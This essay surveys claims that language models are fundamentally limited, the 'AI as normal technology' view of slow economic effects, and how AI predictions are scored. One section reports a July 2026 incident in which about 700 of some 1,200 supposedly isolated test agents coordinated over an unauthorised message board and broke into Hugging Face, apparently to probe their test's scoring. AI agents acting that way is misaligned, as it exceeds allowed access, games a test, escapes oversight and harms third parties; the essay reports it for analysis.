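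*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and two others, gave this position its slogan, "stochastic parrot". It describes a language model as a system that stitches pieces of text together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about the energy used in training, the prejudices in the training text, and readers who mistake fluent output for the words of someone who means them. None of these concerns implies a limit on what models can do, though people often use the phrase as if they did.

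### The possible and the impossible

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors gave a different reason for thinking that chatbots would stay limited. They argued that language models only predict and do not explain (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*). Someone who has seen many apples fall can predict that the next one will. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen without gravity, and so covers cases that nobody has seen. Chomsky and his co-authors also held that language models can learn equally well that the earth is flat and that it is round. In their view, such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint", so they either produce falsehoods along with truths or commit to no answer.

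This describes the ChatGPT of early 2023 rather well, but it is hard to test as a permanent limit, because even a system that makes one false statement in a million produces falsehoods along with truths. The first of the essay's two more specific claims is that such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Current chatbots interpret the sentence correctly, as anyone can check.

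The other claim is that these programs can learn languages no human could, and learn them as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on versions of English that break the usual patterns. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in others they placed a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb, a counting rule that no known language uses. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, although the gap was small for the counting rule. So the claim of equal ease is wrong for these models. Later studies with more languages found a less clear separation between real and impossible languages, and nobody has shown that the languages these models learn more easily are also easier for humans.

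Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that language models refute much of Chomsky's theory. Chomsky had long held that statistics over word sequences can't explain grammar, and that children can learn a language because they are born with much of its structure. His best-known example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical though its words hardly ever occur together. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT, which has no built-in grammar, for more sentences of this type, and it easily produced them. Linguists replied that a child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 times as much text. This difference is a good reason to doubt that children learn as language models do, but it isn't evidence that the models will stop improving.

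### Reliable generalisation

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and badly on those that differ. For example, a network may reverse lists only of the lengths it has practised, whereas a person who understands the procedure can reverse a list of any length. In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, he recommended combining networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. His claim is about ability, but it doesn't specify how reliable a network must be to disprove it, so a critic can count every failure as confirmation and no single success refutes it.

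In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested a claim of this type quantitatively by giving reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, rearranging blocks and taking people across a river. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had to write out every move without tools, and a program checked each move. The team took 25 samples per puzzle size.

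On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Even when Shojaee and colleagues included the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, they failed at about the same size.

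Some decline is inevitable in such a test. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it solves the whole Tower of Hanoi with probability

q^(2ⁿ − 1)

and this falls quickly as disks are added.

| Disks | Moves | Solved, one error per 1,000 moves | Solved, one error per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
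| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically never |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle nearly every time with five disks, but with eight or more, almost none of the solutions in its written reasoning were right. An error rate per move low enough for near-perfect scores with five disks would, if it stayed constant, let the model solve most puzzles with eight, so the rate must rise with the size of the puzzle. The first mistakes are further evidence of this, since the model made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

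The best-known objection is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which is half-joking in form, since Lawsen credits Claude with most of the writing. He argues that the models reached their output length limits and sometimes stopped because their answers were getting long. He also points out that some of the river puzzles were impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), *N* pairs of people can cross in a boat that holds *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Six pairs therefore cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had counted this as a failure by the models.

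The team accepted the correction and dropped those puzzles. Its main result still holds, because models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, solving the puzzle with eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. But stopping early can't explain why, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

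Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard in textbooks, so a model may simply reproduce one. They compare this to a student wanting to use software to do the integrals in a maths exam. The comparison is reasonable for judging what a model can do alone, but not what an agent with access to a computer can do.

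Stronger models still have this weakness. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (February 2026) found that leading models fail on problems with many dependent steps when they have no tools, but that most of the decline disappeared when they could write and run code. *LEAD* (2026) returned to two of Apple's puzzles, again with the solution method in the prompt and no tools. It separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording the result, and compares models that see the whole history with models that see only the present position. These comparisons can show why long sequences go wrong, which Apple's experiment couldn't. Apple's suggestion of "fundamental barriers" also went further than results from a handful of 2025 models allow.

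### Prediction as the wrong route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that predicting text is the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is mathematical. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model never gets back on course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right at the end is

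(1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is one in a thousand, that is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 percent for 10,000. An agent that completes several hours' worth of programming writes far more than 10,000 tokens, so the assumption that it never recovers from an error must be false for such work. Reasoning models often reject a step and try another, and agents receive error messages when their programs crash. But on the hardest of Apple's puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often kept an early wrong answer until its reasoning ended.

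LeCun also argues that text carries too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large model. A common reply is that people who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still become intelligent. In early 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer a question about this correctly by the end of the year. LeCun can reply that describing a table correctly isn't the same as knowing how to handle one, but then he is no longer predicting what a model will get wrong in conversation. Household robots would be a better test of his view. He left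 Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what happens next in video at an abstract level.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn by imitating people instead of from their own experience. A child or an animal tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model in pretraining learns to predict what a person would say next, and gets no feedback from what then happens in the world. Sutton therefore expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that start from imitation. Developers have partly answered him by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This lets models learn from consequences, but only during training, and Sutton wants systems that keep learning for as long as they operate.

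Neither man's main prediction has had a fair test. Both claim that another method will work better, but no system built mainly on either man's method has yet matched chatbots across general tasks. Until one does, progress in chatbots is only indirect evidence against these predictions, because it makes the need for another method less obvious.

### Skill and the ability to learn

The French software engineer François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his definition is

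intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new task / (prior knowledge + experience)

so a system that needs fewer examples to master a harder task is more intelligent. He built a test on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it.

Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, then a new "before" grid for which the solver must produce the "after", without instructions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle from the second version that has a framed rectangle with holes in it and some coloured shapes. The right answer is the rectangle on its own, with each hole filled by the shape that has the same outline, enlarged or shrunk to fit. The solver has to work out the cropping, resizing and matching from the examples.

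| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, published 2019 | About 34% in early 2024 | 88% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2, published 2025 | 3% in May 2025 | Over 90% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, published March 2026 | 0.5% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 |

Results on the first version supported Chollet's view for years. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the models still scored far below people. In December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) said that the test remaining unbeaten after a five-month contest was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Later that month, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with much more computing power, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. That isn't efficient learning in Chollet's sense. Chollet and colleagues also report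 that brute-force search could solve nearly half of the first version's private puzzles, so the test was never as pure a measure as they intended.

ARC Prize designed the second version of its test to resist brute force and tried candidate puzzles on 407 people. Each puzzle in the final tests was solved by at least two people, but on average only 66 percent of people's answers were right. A score of over 90 percent is therefore higher than the typical person's, but below the 100 percent that ARC Prize gives for humans as a group.

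ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve every game and that leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March. Those numbers also need some care. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is

min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

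where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that finishes a level in 100 actions when the human needed 10 gets 1 percent. A low score can thus mean slow success as well as failure. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. But the early models did play badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for these two models.

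GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in September with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another, the Provider Adapter. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, so the model loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries.

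Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 percent on the standard harness and 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), before Astra's release. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games when the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

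The right figure depends on the question. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so its 62.7 percent is the figure to compare with March's 0.5 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that Sol had scored on the standard harness. The 99.9 percent is more informative about what Astra can do as OpenAI's customers use it. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about particular games. By contrast, The Decoder reports that when researchers wrote a harness around a specific game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

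Chollet said in the spring that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When scores did rise, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call it AGI. It also admitted that it had been wrong to predict that AI would need more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels. That count excludes the model's computation between actions. The 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000, while human testers received roughly $13 a game before bonuses.

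By Chollet's own measure, then, a language model with the right software around it can learn some new tasks from little experience. These tasks are narrow, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and developers can train on games of the same type because 25 of them are public.

### Moved goals and changed systems

Defenders of language models often complain, with some justification, that sceptics change their criteria once a model meets them. Sceptics reply, also with some justification, that the developers changed the system after the criticism.

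ARC Prize started work on the second version of its test in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and offered an early version of the third in summer 2025, when the best scores on the second were still very low. The harder versions were therefore not just a response to rising scores, even though each came out as AI systems were beating the previous one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) openly describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so each new one is built from whatever AI still can't do. A low score on a new version is therefore no evidence of a permanent limit. How fast scores rise is more informative. The first version lasted five years, the second a little over one, and the third was more than half solved in six months, though companies now also target these tests much more deliberately.

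The systems have changed at least as much as the tests. The models that Bender and Koller discussed in 2020 had learned only from text, and those that stalled on the first ARC test answered without long reasoning. Developers have since added human ratings, images, reinforcement learning, web search and the ability to run code. Marcus says the ability to run code vindicates him, because a program interpreter is the kind of symbolic system he wanted to add to neural networks. He has a point, but the network now writes the programs itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it can't handle abstract rules.

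A 2026 agent, like GPT-3, is built around a neural network that produces one token at a time, but its training and surrounding software are very different. Whether the two are the same kind of thing depends on what one means by kind. Critics who said that more text and larger networks would not be enough have been largely right about how the improvements came, but those who concluded that chatbots would stay about as limited as they were have been wrong. Several faults did belong to a stage of development, as the crude-but-accelerating argument holds, but engineers had to invent new methods to overcome them.

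### Faults that remain in late 2026

Models still make false statements with confidence. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis published results on 6,000 factual questions that models could decline to answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy, about 53 percent. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88 percent of the time rather than declining, so roughly two in five of all its responses were false. The questions were deliberately hard, and several generations of models have come out since, but the result is still a useful warning that the most accurate model can also be very poor at recognising when it lacks the right answer.

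Reliability is uneven too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 answered 62.5 percent of data-analysis questions correctly on all five attempts. A model could get that score if it had a 91 percent chance of answering each question correctly, with errors falling at random, or if it always succeeded on the same five-eighths of the questions and always failed on the rest. A user could catch the random errors by running the model twice and comparing the answers, but a model that always fails on the same questions would repeat its mistakes.

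Long investigations remain difficult even for models that solve most of the individual steps. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated research problems from November, found that a strong model completed 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations, compared with 13 of 14 for a reference solver. The sample is small, but the gap grew on longer problems. One of these requires discovering 16 laws in sequence, with the last answer depending on constants from the early ones, and another requires finding counterfeit coins in 20 batches from ten mints. GPT-6.1 Sol, at a very high reasoning setting in OpenAI's coding tool, solved at most two of eight instances of any of the longest problems, while the reference solver solved at least 80 percent. These were trial versions, and the researchers had picked them partly because the model did badly on them.

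The weakness in long investigations is related to how little models learn after training, a fault that Sutton and Chollet both emphasise. What a model picks up during a task exists only in its text, its notes and whatever the surrounding software saves, and Astra's two scores show how much can depend on that software. Unlike a new employee, who gets better at the job over a month on a project, a model finishes the month with the same weights, and the next user benefits only if someone has stored the notes or trained a new version.

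## The view that effects will be slow however capable the models are

Someone can expect language models to keep improving quickly and still expect the economy to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it.

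### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to use those products, and adapting organisations and laws to them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and the factors that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | Measured by | Slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
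| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and caution about safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each customer | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and customs |

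The last example shows why Narayanan expects adaptation to take longest. Business software companies now write one program, and thousands of clients adjust their work to it. If AI could write complex software on request, he told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, developers could make a version for each client or even each team. Both the companies and their clients would have to work differently. He thinks this change will take decades, largely regardless of how fast AI improves.

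Suppose a new ability takes one year to invent, two to turn into a reliable product, four for people to learn to use, and 20 for industries to reorganise around. In this hypothetical case the whole process takes 27 years, and making invention ten times faster would save less than one year. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that the later stages can also slow the earlier ones, because developers need to see how products fail in use before they can improve them.

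The speed of progress on benchmarks is therefore not evidence for or against this view. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in September 2025 in a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. They also called the thesis "almost tautological" and declined to describe the world of 2035, which makes the view hard to refute. It can be tested only against what happens after companies release a model.

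### What factories did with electric motors

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts below the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with a large one and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but made goods in much the same way. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest.

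In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the slow electrification of American factories to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. American cities had central power stations from the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. Owners had little reason to abandon a steam-powered factory that still worked, so many waited until it wore out. In *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau applies David's explanation to AI and warns against taking the present lack of measured growth as proof that the tools are overrated.

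Electrification alone can't establish how long AI's effects will take. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls it a good comparison but gives equal weight to two other productivity booms: the one after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technologies, and the one from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, warns that people tend to choose historical analogies with reassuring endings. Electrification has such an ending. AI also reaches users through devices and networks they already have, so it can skip some of the construction that slowed electrification.

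### Firms' adoption and earnings

On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use it in early 2031. But the average firm is small, and a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is probably higher.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 percent of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of all firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. This would fit the view that firms adopt AI faster than they reorganise to use it. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm whose gain from AI grew from 1 percent of earnings to 10 percent would answer "yes" in both years. The answers also depend on managers'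 guesses about how much of their firm's profit came from AI.

Executives don't expect rapid adoption. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. In most of the countries, firms even expected to use generative AI less. If executives are as bad at predicting their own adoption as other people are, the survey is better evidence of their present plans than of what they will be doing in 2029.

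### What work generative AI does

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measured use task by task. In four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, about 14,000 American workers looked at the ten most important tasks of their occupation and marked the ones they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used it for their job.

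Bick and colleagues describe this use as "widespread but shallow". In more than four-fifths of occupations, over 20 percent of workers use generative AI at work, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only about one occupation in six. The highest figure for any single task is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and workers reported no use for driving trucks or collecting samples from patients. Time spent with AI per user at work has been flat since November 2024, even though the models improved greatly. That measure may miss some change, since an agent can do an hour's work while its user does something else.

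Their model of the effect on productivity is

total gain = sum over all tasks of (ω × a × g)

where ω is a task's share of all work, *a* is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and *g* is how much more productive AI makes them. If a task makes up 2 percent of all work, half of those who do it use AI, and it makes them 30 percent more productive, the economy gains 0.3 percent. Narayanan's slides contain a similar estimate. They put AI's share of work hours at 0.5 to 3.5 percent and the resulting productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive.

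The model also shows where the normal-technology view could go wrong. Bick and colleagues assume that a worker adopts AI for a task when the gain exceeds the trouble of using it, so better AI can raise *a* as well as raising *g* directly. How much *a* rises depends on what is holding people back. Someone who found the old AI too clumsy will adopt a better one, but someone whose employer forbids putting patients' records into it will not. Clerical workers use AI less than predictions based on its abilities suggest, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. But people who use AI for one task tend to take it up for others, so adoption may deepen as they gain experience.

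### More code, fewer finished programs

Programming offers an early test of this view because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Researchers also followed 802 developers whose output of code changes doubled. A code change can be a new feature or a corrected typing error, so that doubling doesn't imply twice as much useful software.

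As in AI research, work that AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding what to build, testing and approval, could explain the gap. If coding had been about 36 percent of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30 percent. This calculation is rough because it uses the largest rise in activity, 180 percent, and treats more activity as faster work.

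Even when AI increases finished output, society may benefit less than the increase suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields such as law, competitors may use AI mainly to keep up with each other. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, each lawyer is more productive by one measure, but the case may not end any sooner.

### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford used payroll records to report in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Other studies have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a couple of percent. In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues found no discernible disruption across the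 American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations are perhaps 2 percent of the workforce, so a 19 percent shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than half a percent. The Stanford update's own title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The cause of the shortfall remains disputed, because higher interest rates and a slump in hiring at technology companies hit some of the same occupations. The measurement of exposure is also uncertain. Bick and colleagues say that studies by both Brynjolfsson's and Gimbel's teams judged occupations' exposure partly from chatbot conversations, and that this method is likely to be inaccurate.

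If AI did cause the shortfall, that would be some evidence against the normal-technology view. A company can stop hiring juniors without reorganising anything, so some losses could arrive well before the gains.

### Rapid use and rapid revenue

Critics of the slow view often point out that hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within a few years. Krugman writes in *Technology and Social Change* (2026) that this may be the fastest adoption of any major technology in history, but that its economic effect is still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new ability to everyone overnight, but people still have to learn what to do with it. Vinsel goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) and calls the way people are adopting generative AI entirely normal.

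Their favourite example, the slow uptake of reasoning models, only partly supports their view. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of paying users used them on a given day. But the guide itself reports that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically. The obstacle was a menu that few people opened, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one product update. The guide also says that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after its first two months, which was true of its first year, but growth had picked up again well before the guide came out.

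Revenue is harder to dismiss, because paying customers have presumably found some use for the product. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's times twelve) was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together, the two companies' latest figures equal roughly 0.4 percent of American output, though many of the customers are abroad.

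Revenue measures what customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it. A firm may pay for a trial that produces nothing useful, or buy AI because its competitors do. So the present figures are compatible with slow effects, but continued growth at this speed would not be. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year for another three years, it would equal more than a tenth of American output, and customers could hardly spend that much on something that left their work unchanged.

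### Agents that fit into existing jobs

Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a company might be able to give an AI agent an email account and a list of duties, as it would a new employee. If so, most of the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would be unnecessary. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects.

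The large electric motor that replaced a steam engine was also easy to fit into an existing factory, but factories gained little from electricity during that period. Agents that do the same jobs in the same order as before may be similarly disappointing. But unlike a motor, which couldn't help plan a new factory, a capable agent might help a company reorganise.

Radiology is a more direct test of whether ability is enough. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts instead show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody seems to have explained this by identifying something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Someone has to take responsibility for a diagnosis, for example. Other obstacles have nothing to do with the technology.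 American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century systems, despite the large and obvious drawbacks of not modernising them.

The argument about agents is sound if they become able to take over whole jobs and if employers, customers and courts accept them in that role. Neither has happened on a large scale. But *AI is not normal technology* points out that gradual effects so far don't settle whether later ones will be slow, because a technology unlike any before it could also start slowly.

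### Harm that needs no adoption

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. They had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Willison (2026) calls the attack accidental. *AI 183 pre post mortem* describes the outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research as partial.

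The incident contradicts part of the normal-technology view. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, the benefits and risks of AI arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. Here an internal model caused harm during testing, without any customer adopting it. One could call the test deployment, because OpenAI had given the agents computers and tools, but then slow adoption wouldn't protect against such harms. The guide also says that keeping AI under control doesn't seem "particularly hard", which looks too confident after July.

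The break-in has little bearing on how fast AI will change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept the economic argument and reject the safety one.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In a footnote to the guide, they conceded that the thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this concession part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026). He still held that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will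 suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan again predicted that AI's effects would take decades, not months or years. *At a glance* lists essays by Narayanan and Kapoor, including one from June on why AI won't replace software engineers and one from August on why agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The August essay is based on two case studies in which agents did the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected the results.

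### Slow effects or delayed ones

Effects that are slow and effects that are merely late look the same at first. If C(t) is what AI can do at time *t* and E(t) is its effect on the economy, a pure delay of *L* years means

E(t) = C(t − L)

so a rise in ability that took three years would produce its effects in three years as well, only later. If effects are slow, E rises by no more than a certain amount each year, however fast C rises. People then have decades to adapt, while after a delay they could face rapid change following years of reassuring statistics. The history of electric motors contains something of both. The spread of motors was slow, but productivity in manufacturing rose quickly once it began to rise.

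Tracking firms after they start using AI would be the most useful way to tell whether its effects are delayed or slow. Researchers could group firms by the year in which they first reorganised a whole operation around AI, then follow the output sold per worker. If effects are delayed, this measure should change little in the earliest group for some years and then rise steeply, and later groups should repeat the pattern. It may even dip at first. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* notes that spending on new systems and training can lower measured productivity before raising it. If effects are slow, output per worker should rise gradually in every group. New firms would provide a further check, since they have no old routines to change. If their output per worker rises far above that of similar older firms, reorganisation is the obstacle, and competition could remove it faster than the older firms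 would by themselves.

National statistics will later show whether the effects were delayed or are simply slow. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) discusses three scenarios from Anthropic, in which the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year and so doubles in about 29, 13 or 5 years. By comparison, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Both views are compatible with growth near 2.4 percent for now. A jump to 5 percent within a few years would fit a delay, while annual growth half a percentage point higher through the 2030s would fit slow effects. Growth could also rise for a while and then fall back, a case that Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare to the light bulb in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). The light bulb left output per hour permanently higher but stopped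 adding to its growth once everyone had one.

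## How predictions made since 2022 have turned out

Scoring a prediction requires an event, a deadline, and a probability. The event has to be clear enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened. Many well-known statements about language models lack at least one of these. "AI has hit a wall" has no date, and nobody has said how little progress would count as a wall. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. He gave a year, but "may" fits almost any probability, so almost no outcome could show he was wrong. Shumer's statement in February 2026 that the capability for massive disruption "could" arrive by the end of the year has the same problem.

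Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a more careful bet at the end of 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At these stakes, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

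Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Event | Happened? | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a mathematics contest | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
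| AI passes a driving test | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Unemployment doubles | No | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.18** | **0.16** |

The bold forecaster did better on the first two events but scored worse overall because of one confident mistake. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives real scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Scores are comparable only on similar questions, since everyone does well on easy ones.

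### How researchers' expectations moved

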